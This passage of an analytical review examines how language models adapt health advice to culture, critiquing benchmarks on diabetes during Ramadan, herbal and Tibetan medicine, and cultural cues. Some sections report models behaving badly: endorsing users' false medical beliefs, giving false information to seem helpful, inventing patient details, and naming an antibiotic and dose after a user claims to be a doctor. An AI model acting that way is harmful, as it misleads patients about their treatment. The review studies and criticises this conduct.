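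A model should not treat these boundaries as exact. The original publication gave 3.5 as the start of the moderate range, and a later correction changed it to 3.25, so a model that retrieved the original would have no category for a patient who scored 3.25. Orabi and colleagues raise a more serious objection: experts agreed on the points instead of deriving them from what happened to patients. They review studies that tested the tool using AUC, the probability that a patient who later has a complication scored higher than one who does not, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was about 0.61 in a study in the United Arab Emirates and about 0.78 in one in Malaysia, where the tool also flagged too many people as high-risk. In Bangladesh, 71% of patients rated at moderate or high risk fasted safely. These studies tested the 2021 version, and the update may do better.

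Orabi and colleagues conclude that clinicians should guide patients but let them decide. Their panel also agreed that fasting doesn't increase illness or death among people with diabetes who practise basic self-management. That should not fully reassure Yusuf, because the same article cites a large study in which severe episodes of low blood sugar became more common in Ramadan, especially among people on insulin or sulfonylureas. Newer drugs and better education may have reduced the risk since then. A model should tell Yusuf that experts agree about the danger of his tablets, even though they disagree about the score.

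Yusuf might still fast if a model refused to discuss fasting with him. *Association between the 2026 IDF-DAR risk category and Ramadan fasting intention* (Polat, Tunç Karaman et al., 2026) surveyed 488 adults with diabetes at a clinic in Türkiye during Ramadan. Of the high-risk patients, 20.9% intended to fast for the rest of the month, compared with 46.5% at moderate risk and 38.9% at low risk. The patients answered before learning their risk scores, so the study doesn't show how many would have ignored a warning. But those who had fasted the year before were far more likely to intend to fast again, and Yusuf fasts every year. If a model told him only that he shouldn't fast, he might well do so without any advice about his tablets.

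A better answer would be:

> Gliclazide can make your blood sugar fall dangerously low while you aren't eating. Before you fast, ask your doctor or pharmacist to review the dose and timing and work out how risky fasting is for you. If the risk is high, doctors advise against fasting, and Islamic guidance supports an exemption. An imam can tell you how to make up for missed days. If you do fast, check your blood sugar during the day and break the fast at once if you feel unwell, even just before sunset.

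*Improving knowledge on the management of diabetes mellitus during Ramadan* explains that Muslims who can't fast for a valid reason usually compensate through *fidya*, giving meals or money to poor people for each missed day. Mentioning this shows Yusuf a way to meet his religious duty without risking his health. The model leaves the details to an imam because it has no authority to give a religious ruling. The last words of the answer address the danger of continuing to fast with low blood sugar when the evening meal is near. *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?* cites a study in which 75% of participants did this.

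Amina's mother, who was skipping meals to lose weight, would need the same warning about gliclazide but not the advice about exemptions and imams.

### False and dangerous beliefs

Yusuf's wish to fast is a goal, and a model can respect it without saying anything false. Doing so is harder when a patient holds a mistaken belief about the biology. Bui and colleagues warn that people could misuse research on adaptation to justify harmful medical answers.

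Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good advise doctors to challenge a patient's account of an illness only if it affects care, and the same rule works for models. Suppose the mother in Oaxaca thinks a fright caused her diabetes, but takes her tablets. The model can say that the tablets will lower her blood sugar whatever caused the illness, which is true on both her account and the doctor's. It doesn't have to correct her, but it shouldn't tell her she is right. If her child asks directly whether a fright can cause diabetes, the model should give the biomedical answer and say that it is the biomedical one.

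Now suppose she wants to replace the tablets with cinnamon tea. The American Diabetes Association's standards encourage cinnamon as a seasoning but do not recommend it for controlling blood sugar, so the model can accept the tea but not the plan:

> She can keep drinking cinnamon tea if she enjoys it, as long as it has no sugar in it. It won't control her diabetes, so it can't replace the tablets. If she stops them, her blood sugar could rise for some time before she feels ill. Do you know what worries her about taking them?

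The reply doesn't mock the tea or call it an equally valid treatment. The question at the end matters because the tea may not be the real issue. She may fear side effects or be unable to afford the tablets, and telling her more about cinnamon wouldn't solve either problem.

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated views "sycophancy". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces it partly to training on people's ratings, because a model seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. Cultural adaptation could make this worse, because a model rewarded for matching a community's beliefs may not learn to treat a value, such as "family should decide", differently from a factual claim, such as "this herb cures diabetes".

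*When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested how models respond to illogical requests for medical information. The models tended to put helpfulness ahead of honesty and produced false information, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the requests as illogical. The researchers infer that models would be even worse at resisting subtler errors. That is plausible, but a subtle error in a patient's sincere question is a different test from an instruction to write something absurd.

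Newer studies use questions more like those patients ask. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) put a false claim inside a medical question, recorded the model's answer, and then had the user argue back. When the first answer was wrong, an automatic judge decided whether its medical content matched the user's claim, ignoring polite phrases. Ignoring them is also sensible when evaluating cultural adaptation, because a model can say "I understand why your family trusts this remedy" and still give correct advice.

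A model's wrong answer can match the user's claim without being caused by it. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 such questions wrong, and 20 of the wrong answers match what the user said. If the model also gives eight of those 20 answers when the user makes no claim, the user's claim probably caused only the other 12. The eight come from ordinary gaps in knowledge, which training the model to disagree with users wouldn't fix.

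How wrong the belief is may also matter. Unlike earlier medical studies, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) deliberately varies this. For instance, a patient might believe that cinnamon helps a little, works as well as tablets, or makes tablets dangerous. A model that rejects only the last belief could still leave the mother without treatment. The paper also cites research in which larger models resisted false beliefs better, but models that reason before answering sometimes found justifications for them. Models trained to be warmer endorsed false beliefs more often. This is a problem for developers of health chatbots, since participants in the Latin American workshops wanted warmth and empathy.

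Users can also put pressure on a model by claiming authority. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical models in several languages, includes false beliefs such as homeopathy curing chronic illness. Its questions come from either a doctor who asserts something confidently or a layperson who has heard it somewhere. In Córdoba, the workshop chatbot declined to prescribe for one of the professionals, but named an antibiotic when he said he was a doctor. After some flattery, it also gave him the dose of a drug for a urinary infection. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model, but any patient can still make the same claim. A model can explain more to someone who says they are a doctor, but the claim is no reason to change what it says is true.

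## How models treat traditional medicine and cultural details in a case

Suppose the mother's healer gives her dried leaves for her diabetes, and her child asks a model whether she can take them with her tablets. If the model has no information about the plant, it can't warn them that the leaves may also lower blood sugar. This information matters even if the leaves don't treat diabetes, since she may take them anyway. A model can also go wrong if the word "Zapotec" changes its answer to a medical question that doesn't depend on it.

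### African herbal remedies

Traditional medicine is healing knowledge and practice rooted in a particular culture. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested medical language models' knowledge of African herbal remedies and whether the models favour drugs over them. The researchers searched a database of medical research for English-language studies from 2020 to 2024 and collected more than 130 country–remedy pairs from ten countries. One pair is Uganda and bitter leaf, a plant whose leaves and roots people there use for fever and malaria.

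The researchers say they kept a remedy only if published studies had found it about as effective and safe as an established drug. But their screening checklist, which required a minimum standard of evidence, let a study pass without safety data or a control group. They also concede that the herb and the drug may not be equivalent in every case.

In the first test, each question offered two herbs and two drugs as answers. In one published example, about a man in Cameroon with malaria, the options are the plant *Spilanthes oleracea* (the right answer), dwarf palm, chloroquine and the diabetes drug metformin. The test gave five open medical models the options alone, the options with the full question, and both with false notes beside the options, such as "widely used in rural Southeast Asia".

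| Model | Options alone: either herb | Full question: right herb | Full question: wrong herb | Full question: either drug | False notes: right herb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 52.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 1.9% | 52.4% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 53.8% | 47.9% | 37.1% | 15.0% | 57.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 78.5% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 13.9% | 59.2% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 55.9% | 47.9% | 37.1% | 15.0% | 49.4% |
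| UltraMedical 70B | 48.9% | 52.4% | 37.8% | 9.9% | 56.0% |

The two 8B models have identical results for the full question, which suggests a copying error in the paper.

With the options alone, four of the models chose the right herb about a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing. Scores were higher on the full question, which asked outright for a "traditional medicinal herbal plant". Nimo and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that context helps models identify the right remedy, but a model that could only tell plants from drugs would score 50% on this question. The models followed the instruction to choose a plant, but when they chose a herb, it was the right one between 50% and 58% of the time, which is little better than chance.

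The false notes raised every model's score, by up to 10.3 points. Nimo and colleagues take this as a sign that superficial cues sway the models. However, the prompt with the notes also repeated the instruction to choose a traditional remedy, and most of the models then chose drugs less often. The repeated instruction could explain much of the improvement.

### Two scores for bias towards drugs

The second test gave three of the smaller models a description of a patient and compared two ways of completing it, with a herb or with a drug. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the share of cases in which the model finds the drug at least as probable:

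CBS = (1/n) Σ 1[log P(b | x) ≥ log P(a | x)]

Here x is the prompt, a the herb, b the drug and n the number of cases. As in the homogenisation rate, the term in square brackets is 1 or 0. Each log-probability is averaged over the tokens in the name. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. Without examples in the prompt, BioMistral scored about 0.73 and the other two models about 0.80. Adding a few worked examples lowered scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Giving the model a role to play lowered BioMistral's score to about 0.63, but UltraMedical 8B still very strongly preferred drugs.

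A serious flaw in the score is that a model may give a drug's name a higher probability simply because the name appeared more often in its training data. Suppose the log-probability of "chloroquine" is −3 in an unrelated sentence and −2 after a description of a man with malaria, while the log-probability of the herb "Spilanthes oleracea" rises from −7 to −4. The description raises the herb's log-probability by three times as much as the drug's, but the case still counts as bias towards the drug because −2 is greater than −4.

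Preferring the drug may also be medically sound, because malaria can kill within days. But the usual treatment is a combination of drugs based on artemisinin, which was not among the options for the man in Cameroon. Malaria parasites in most of Africa have long been resistant to chloroquine, so a model with good medical knowledge might reject both the herb and the drug.

The second score, Cultural Bias Attribution (CBA), is meant to show whether the preference comes from the prompt. It uses a method called integrated gradients, which starts from a prompt without the cultural details, adds them gradually, and estimates how much each word contributes to the probability of a treatment. In theory, these contributions add up to the total change:

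IG(x, b) = log P(b | x) − log P(b | x₀)

where x₀ is the prompt without cultural details. CBA is the share of cases in which this total is at least as high for the drug as for the herb:

CBA = (1/n) Σ 1[IG(x, b) ≥ IG(x, a)]

The subtraction cancels out how common each name is and how effective the model rates each treatment, so CBA measures only which treatment the cultural details favoured. BioMistral's CBA without examples was about 0.55, which means the cultural details favoured the drug slightly more often than the herb.

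Under Nimo and colleagues' formula, a high CBA means that the details usually helped the drug more than the local remedy. They interpret a high CBA with a moderate CBS the opposite way, as a sign that a good prompt can shift a model towards local remedies. The two scores are therefore weak evidence about cultural bias, but the multiple-choice results do show that the models lack knowledge. All five models are old and specialised, so newer general models may know more.

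### Reading Tibetan medicine through other systems

A model with knowledge of several medical systems can still mix them up. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on Tibetan medicine, which explains illness as an imbalance among three humours. Its 4,719 questions cover 467 diseases and draw on the *Four Tantras*, the system's foundational text. GPT-5.4 drafted the questions and correct answers in Tibetan, and experts checked them.

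In the multiple-choice questions, one wrong answer used Tibetan medical ideas incorrectly. The researchers got the other two wrong answers by giving a neutral description of the case to three practitioners of Chinese medicine and three biomedical doctors, who answered as they would in their own systems. A model's mistakes therefore indicate which system it may have followed.

Without an example in the prompt, average accuracy ranged from 40.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.6% for Qwen3.5, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.1%, but scored 90.7% on lifestyle advice and 31.4% on naming the disease. Lifestyle advice may overlap more with what other medical systems recommend. In open-ended answers, most models wrote fluent Tibetan with poor medical content, so a reader could not judge the advice by how well it was written.

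To measure whether mistakes drifted towards other systems, the researchers calculated

drift = log[(N_Chinese + N_biomedical + 0.5) / (N_Tibetan + 0.5)]

where each N counts the wrong answers of that type. All the models scored above zero, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as systematic drift. But each question has two wrong answers from outside Tibetan medicine and only one from inside it. A model that chose among the wrong answers at random would score about log 2, or 0.69. The real scores ranged from about 0.48 to 0.91, so between 62% and 71% of mistakes came from outside, compared with 67% by chance. This is hardly evidence of drift.

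Comparing the two outside systems, Chinese medicine and biomedicine, is fairer because each question has one wrong answer from each. GLM-4.7 chose the Chinese answer about 1.7 times as often as the biomedical one, while Claude leaned slightly towards biomedicine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training text explains part of the difference. They also think models are more likely to choose Chinese answers because Chinese medical terms superficially resemble Tibetan ones.

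In a follow-up test, the researchers took treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly and offered it three valid treatments, one from each system. Four models kept the Tibetan answer 72–85% of the time, Claude about 58% and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 50%. Lucky guesses account for only some of the switching. Claude got about 44% of the treatment questions right in the main test. If it knew 25 answers in 100 and guessed the rest, about 19 more would be right by luck. In the follow-up, it would keep all 25 and, by guessing again among the three treatments, about six of the 19. That is 71% of its 44 correct answers, well above the actual 58%.

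The prompt also requested only "the most appropriate answer", with no instruction to follow Tibetan medicine. The language and terms of a question usually imply that the model should follow it, but if a question contains little more than the name of a disease, choosing a biomedical treatment is not an obvious mistake.

DeepSeek's results in a harder test are more convincing. When the researchers replaced the valid Chinese treatment with one that was wrong even in Chinese medicine, DeepSeek chose it 40.5% of the time and the Tibetan treatment 24.0%. The other five models chose the wrong Chinese treatment in fewer than 12% of cases.

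### Comparisons with practitioners of Chinese medicine

Models have had far more text about Chinese medicine to learn from, and their exam results are much better. For *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 38,279 questions from Chinese licensing exams. Three licensed practitioners answered each question in a subset of 4,801, and at least two of the three were right on 64.9% of them. Nine of 29 small open models did better, with the best scoring 86.7%, and all nine were from the Qwen family. Training data mattered more than size. On the full set, Qwen2 1.5B scored 60.8%, while Gemma 3 12B, a Western model eight times as large, scored 39.6%.

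The models may have memorized some of the answers. The three practitioners largely agreed on which questions were hard, but the best model did about equally well on the questions all three missed (87.3% correct) and those all three got right (86.5%). Some questions came from exam papers on the web, which could well have been in the training text.

Choosing a prescription is also easier for models than writing one. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.6% accuracy when models chose a prescription from five options, but a score of only 32.7 out of 100 when they had to write one. The second score measures overlap with the herbs that one physician prescribed. Since another physician might reasonably choose different herbs, this score probably understates how many prescriptions were acceptable.

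In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 16 models from 2025 or earlier each wrote a diagnosis, prescription and advice for 60 real outpatients. Sixty practising physicians did the same for six cases each. Five senior specialists then scored the reports from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 points higher than the physicians on average and beat their average score in 58 of the 60 cases. GPT-5 beat it in 55.

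The physicians may not have been the right comparison group. Eleven of them were paediatricians, and another 18 specialised in massage or acupuncture. They could state which cases they preferred, but the youngest patient was 26, so the paediatricians could not choose cases in their specialty. The models' largest leads were in medical advice and instructions for taking the medicine, where a longer answer can easily look better. The models also added explanations in brackets and mixed English into Chinese text, which may have revealed which reports they wrote.

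The scores understate how worrying the models' prescriptions are. Most of the leading models prescribed more herbs and a higher total dose than the physicians. When both prescribed bupleurum root, the models' dose was 7.6 grams higher on average. Models also invented facts about patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to a case of cough and prescribed a seed to treat the insomnia, and GPT-5 added an irregular heartbeat to a case of kidney disease.

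Specialised training did not prevent such errors. BianCang, a model built for Chinese medicine, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis. BenCao, which the researchers had adapted from GPT-4o, did better than GPT-4o but worse than the best general models.

The language a case is written in can also matter. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Physician-Generated Acupuncture Treatment Protocols*, gave 14 published cases to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in both Chinese and English. Senior physicians rated the models' choices of acupuncture points alongside those in the original reports. DeepSeek generally did better in Chinese and GPT-5 in English. The published treatments scored lower than three of the four sets of model answers for how well the points fit the patient's overall pattern of symptoms. These differences are only suggestive because there were so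 few cases.

### Knowing a system and knowing whether it works

All these tests measure agreement with a medical system's texts or practitioners. Answering every question about the *Four Tantras* correctly would not show that the treatments work. The physicians in Liu and Guo's study judged whether the points followed the rules of acupuncture, not whether patients recovered, although Liu and Guo describe the ratings as a way to assess therapeutic effectiveness. Evidence about recovery has to come from trials. Liu and Guo cite a large analysis of patient data that found "small to moderate" effects on chronic pain.

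Exam scores are also a poor measure of safety. *AyurParam* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on classical texts and educational material about Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. The model answered 41% of exam questions correctly in English and 38% in Hindi. Its developers acknowledge that the exam does not test whether the model's advice is safe or how it would reason in a realistic consultation.

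For the mother's dried leaves, a model should distinguish what healers use the plant for from what trials have found. If the child names the plant and the model knows of its traditional use but of no good trials, it could answer:

> Some healers use this plant for diabetes, but I don't know of good trials showing that it works, so it shouldn't replace her tablets. It might still lower her blood sugar, which could be dangerous with some diabetes drugs. Which tablets does she take?

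This answer is useful whether or not the child believes in the remedy, and it depends on the model knowing something about the plant.

### Irrelevant cultural details in exam questions

Some cultural details, such as Yusuf's plan to fast, should change an answer, but others are irrelevant to the diagnosis. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested whether models ignore irrelevant details. They used a language model to rewrite 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, for three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. For each group, one version changed the patient's identity ("a 39-year-old Muslim man"), one changed the setting (symptoms that began at a family wedding), and one changed both.

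They also wrote a neutral version, which added that the patient had arrived with a family member and shown identification. With the originals, this made 1,650 questions (150 × 11). A clinician checked that the right answer stayed the same in every version.

The table shows accuracy when models gave only an answer and when they first explained it in two or three sentences. The identity and setting columns are averages over the three groups.

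| Model | Answer only: original | Answer only: neutral | Answer only: identity and setting | Explained: original | Explained: identity and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 94.0% | 86.9% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 60.7% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.0% | 72.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 75.3% |

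GPT-5.2 lost about six points when the questions included both the identity and the setting. The neutral sentence alone lowered its score by two points, so a third of this loss may have nothing to do with culture. Compared with the neutral version, including both details lowered the score by about four points, while changing only one made almost no difference. When GPT-5.2 had to explain its answers, the loss from both details fell to 2.7 points.

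Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to identity than to setting, and that adding identity alone harms performance nearly as much as adding both. Their accuracy figures don't support the second claim. For DeepSeek-R1, adding identity alone slightly raised accuracy, while adding both lowered it by almost six points.

### How much 150 questions can show

Each of the 150 questions is worth 0.67 percentage points. GPT-5.2 answered 139 questions correctly in their original form and 128 to 131 when both details were included, depending on the group. That is a loss of eight to eleven questions, or five to eight compared with the neutral version.

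The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy when models explained their answers. For GPT-5.2, the intervals were −8.2 to 1.4 points for Indigenous Canadians, −8.2 to 0.0 for Middle Eastern Muslims and −4.8 to 3.4 for Southeast Asians. All three include zero, as do nine of the twelve intervals for the other models.

The paper's charts also show overlapping intervals for the different versions, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks because every model answered the same questions in each version. It is more useful to compare how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. For GPT-5.2 and the Indigenous Canadian versions, the published rates imply that nine answers became wrong and four became right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 27%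 of the time.

Nearly all the models did somewhat worse with both details in every group, which makes a small real effect plausible. But the three groups share the same 150 questions, so their results are not independent. The researchers also report an overall test with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for every model, but so few changed answers could hardly produce a value that low.

The control also has problems. It added one neutral sentence, while the versions with both details changed the question in two places, so a fairer control would have made two neutral changes. In the runs with explanations, four of the five models gave exactly the same answers with and without the neutral sentence. This is surprising because the sentence lowered Llama's score by four points in the other runs.

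Some of the cultural details may also have been medically relevant. In one original question, a man's chest pain begins at a bar, while in a version for Middle Eastern Muslims it begins after a heavy meal at a religious gathering. The right answer may be the same, but the heavy meal could make the question harder by making indigestion look more likely.

The models' explanations offer some evidence of stereotyping. In explanations that mentioned culture, the researchers found assumptions that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or guesses about the patient's diet, without support in the question. The explanations sometimes relied on these assumptions instead of more important symptoms.

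The researchers also report that more than half of such explanations led to wrong answers. Their count for DeepSeek-R1 cannot be right, because it includes 210 wrong answers to questions with both details, while the model's accuracy implies only about 56.

### Advice for differently described patients

A description of the patient can change how a model writes its advice, even if the diagnosis stays the same. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) combined four age groups, three sexes and seven American ethnic categories into 84 patient profiles. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote 500 medical questions for each profile without seeing the profile. It then answered them with the profile at the start of the prompt, which produced 42,000 answers.

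The researchers measured readability with the Flesch reading ease score, in which a higher score means easier reading. Advice for intersex patients scored −3.5 on average, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. Among ethnic groups, American Indians and Alaska Natives got the least readable advice in all five medical fields, followed by Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The advice they got also tended to be longer.

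These scores are strange, because even the advice for men would count as extremely difficult to read. A second formula gave a reading level of more than 22 years of schooling. If the researchers used the standard versions of both formulas, the advice for women averaged about 41 words per sentence. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, but they often write lists without full stops, which software can mistake for one long sentence, so some of the differences may come from formatting. Repeating a long label such as "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" would also make an answer longer and lower its score.

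Kondrup and Imouza found differences about twice as large when they combined sex and ethnicity. They compared the largest gaps between groups, which would grow even if the effects of sex and ethnicity simply added together. Differences in how often the advice suggested an emergency were at most 0.004. With 6,000 answers per ethnic group, even a difference that small can be statistically significant without mattering to patients.

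The study did not check whether the advice was correct or suited the patients. A longer answer might include a useful fact about local care or make a warning easier to miss. In the diabetes case, a clinic could ask a model the same question with and without the word "Zapotec", then have a nurse check whether the drugs, doses and warnings had changed.

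## Adapting health conversations to what a user has said

People seldom describe their background to a model all at once. The child in the diabetes case might mention in March that the mother boils herbs every morning, and in April that her eldest son takes her to the clinic and speaks for her there. In May, the child asks why the mother gets dizzy before lunch. In a good answer, the model would ask which herbs she uses, since they may be lowering her blood sugar along with the tablets, and might suggest that the son tell the nurse about the dizziness. The model can do this by using what the child has already said, without guessing at Zapotec customs.

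### Norms that show only in earlier conversations

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt health conversations to what a user has said. Its health test, CCBench-Health (July 2026), covers Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. A language model extracted 13 to 20 norms per culture from health profiles by Mosaica, a knowledge base whose specialists interview members of each community. The model also named the values behind each norm, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

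They then created ten personas per culture, 60 in all. For each persona, they decided at random whether the person held each of the culture's values (+1) or rejected it (−1). The persona's stance on a norm N is the average over the values behind it:

μ(N) = (1/n) Σ A(v)

Here n is the number of values behind the norm, and A(v) is the score of +1 or −1 for each value. A persona follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if it is zero.

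One Afghan norm, for example, is to hesitate before asking questions or disagreeing with an authority. It reflects two values, respect for authority and politeness. If a persona respects authority but rejects politeness, the average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so she is neutral and the test excludes this norm for her. If she held both values, the average would be 1 and she would follow the norm.

A norm that depends on only one value can never be neutral. Eating halal food and fasting in Ramadan both depend on religious adherence alone, so every Afghan persona does both or neither. The test leaves out the many people who eat halal food but don't fast, perhaps because a doctor advised against it. Still, random values are an improvement on tests in which everyone from a culture follows its customs.

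GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each persona. Fifteen began with real people's opening messages to ChatGPT, and three with questions about health or daily life. The personas never state their nationality, ethnicity or religion, but they might mention halal food, open with "Namaste", or keep saying "yes" to show that they are listening rather than agreeing. Many of the conversations reveal no norm, which is also true of most real chat histories.

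Each model then answered 52 questions from online health forums for every persona, for a total of 3,120 combinations. GPT-5.2 wrote checklists with a recommendation for each norm that the persona follows or avoids. For someone who fasts during Ramadan, the recommendation might be to take medicine after sunset. GPT-5.2 also judged whether each answer met each recommendation.

### What a score of 0.115 means

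The follow rate is the share of recommendations that a model's answers met for norms the personas follow, and the avoid rate is the same share for norms they avoid. With the earlier conversations in its prompt, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

(2 × 0.065 × 0.517) / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

An ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a model can't get a good score by doing well on only one.

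GPT-5.2's avoid rate, which Varadarajan and colleagues call "stereotype resistance", was 51.7% when the model saw the conversation and 47.3% when it saw only the health question. More than nine-tenths of the apparent resistance was therefore GPT-5.2's default behaviour. For example, an answer that never mentions herbal remedies suits people who don't use them, whether or not the model knows this about them. The researchers also think that default answers explain most of the models' success on this measure.

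The conversations raised GPT-5.2's avoid rate by 4.4 percentage points and its follow rate by 3.0, so it gained about equally little from conversations with personas who avoided a norm and with those who followed it. The published overall scores overstate the improvement, because the results table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.036 without a conversation, while the score calculated from the two rates in the same table is 0.065.

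The default also explains the paper's finding that models adapted less to personas who followed more of their culture's norms. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that models treat such people as outliers, but GPT-5.2's rates without any conversation would produce the same pattern. At those rates, a persona who follows two norms and avoids eight would have about 39% of her recommendations met, and one who follows eight and avoids two would have about 12%, even though the model would have no information about either persona.

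### Reasoning about culture and stating the norms

The researchers tried two ways of helping the models. One told the model to look through the conversations for cultural cues, step by step, and work out how they should affect its advice. The other listed the persona's norms in the system prompt and said whether the persona followed each one, so the model had nothing left to infer. Each cell below gives the follow rate and then the avoid rate. (The paper's text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the five models, but its results table has DeepSeek-R1.)

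| Model | Question only | With conversations | With conversations and reasoning | With norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5%, 47.3% | 6.5%, 51.7% | 10.3%, 52.5% | 22.2%, 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1%, 38.2% | 4.9%, 45.3% | 10.5%, 46.9% | 26.7%, 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3%, 38.2% | 4.4%, 46.0% | 5.1%, 46.4% | 23.7%, 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.8%, 39.7% | 2.6%, 37.9% | 3.8%, 39.0% | 14.5%, 25.5% |
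| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.4%, 28.6% | 6.2%, 43.7% | 6.4%, 13.6% | 0.9%, 0.9% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 0.115 to 0.172 and Gemini's from 0.088 to 0.172, but did little for DeepSeek and Llama. Stating the norms helped more, raising GPT-5.2's score to 0.309 and Gemini's to 0.318. Qwen's low scores reflect a technical failure, because with extra context it often produced long reasoning and no answer.

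However, stating the norms worsened the avoid rate. DeepSeek's fell to 27.7%, from 38.2% when it knew nothing about the persona, and Llama's fell similarly. Perhaps a list of customs leads a model to bring them up even when the list says the person rejects them. If so, a clinic might do better to leave "doesn't use herbal medicine" out of a patient's notes unless it matters to her treatment.

Even when the norms were stated, the models met at best about a quarter of the recommendations for norms the personas followed. The checklists may partly explain this. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids almost 16 norms, and an answer must reflect all of them to get full marks. GPT-5.2 had selected questions that it rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but the Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates that contain the number 4 and keeping the body intact after death.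 Both would be very out of place in a doctor's advice about a rash, so even a good model shouldn't be expected to score close to 100%.

Some of the norms are also bad for people's health, such as the Vietnamese norm of stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade. A sensible recommendation would explain why the patient should finish the course, while a careless one might make stopping easier. The score does not measure whether the medical advice is correct, so a developer who trained a model to maximise the score would need to check that separately.

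### Differences between the six cultures

The models did worst with Afghan personas, whose average overall score was 0.088. Māori personas had notably high avoid rates. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that Māori words and customs are distinctive, which makes them easy for a model to detect, and that training text covers some cultures better than others. Both may be true, but the lists of norms also differ between cultures. The Afghan list includes preferring a female voice and keeping a headscarf on during an examination, which are irrelevant to a typed answer to most health questions.

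With Afghan and Nepali personas, the models did better on communication norms, which showed only in the persona's style, than on practices the persona had stated outright. This advantage came mostly from norms the personas avoided, where a model can succeed by default without detecting the persona's style. With Māori personas, the models did better on practices.

The scoring is unreliable. Two people marked a sample of 50 answers and agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. The researchers call this moderate to high, but it is low for a yes-or-no decision. If 70% of the right answers were "no", a judge that always said "no" would do better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and the checklists and marked its own answers, so its narrow lead over Gemini and Qwen with the conversations means little. The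 jump in follow rates when the prompt stated the norms is more believable, since random marking errors would tend to shrink such a difference.

### Emotional support for people in distress

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureCare, a dataset containing 462 Reddit posts by distressed people from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish cultures. Most of the Chinese posts came from people in English-speaking countries. Annotators from each culture marked the cultural cues in the posts. In one post, a 17-year-old from Sudan writes that therapy isn't an option because of stigma, but that boxing might help with his anger.

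The researchers asked three small open models to reply as an ordinary Reddit user, and tried four ways of adapting the replies. The first had the model role-play someone from the poster's culture. The second gave it guidelines based on a questionnaire for assessing counsellors' cross-cultural skills. The third added the marked cues to the prompt, and the fourth combined the other three. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies out of 5. Each cell gives the average score for emotional support, followed by the average for cultural awareness.

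| Method | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.58, 3.37 | 4.00, 3.24 | 4.15, 3.12 |
| Role-play | 4.58, 3.51 | 3.99, 3.61 | 4.07, 3.26 |
| Guidelines | 4.76, 3.69 | 4.41, 3.49 | 4.44, 3.30 |
| Marked cues | 4.79, 3.59 | 4.35, 3.44 | 4.36, 3.34 |
| All three | 4.85, 4.16 | 4.31, 3.77 | 4.18, 3.53 |

The combination gave the highest cultural awareness in every model, but in Llama and Qwen it gave less emotional support than the guidelines alone. It also made almost no difference to these two models' cultural awareness with German posts. In Llama, role-play raised cultural awareness more than either the guidelines or the cues did, so Liu and colleagues aren't quite right to conclude that it does worse than them on both measures.

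Two raters from each of the four cultures also chose the best replies, using 30 posts for each model. For cultural awareness, the combination won in eight of the 12 pairings of model and culture, and the marked cues alone won in the other four. Both methods put the cues in the prompt. The cues were already in the posts, so marking them only showed the model which words mattered. A chatbot won't usually have a person to mark the cues, and CCBench-Health suggests that models gain less when they have to find them themselves.

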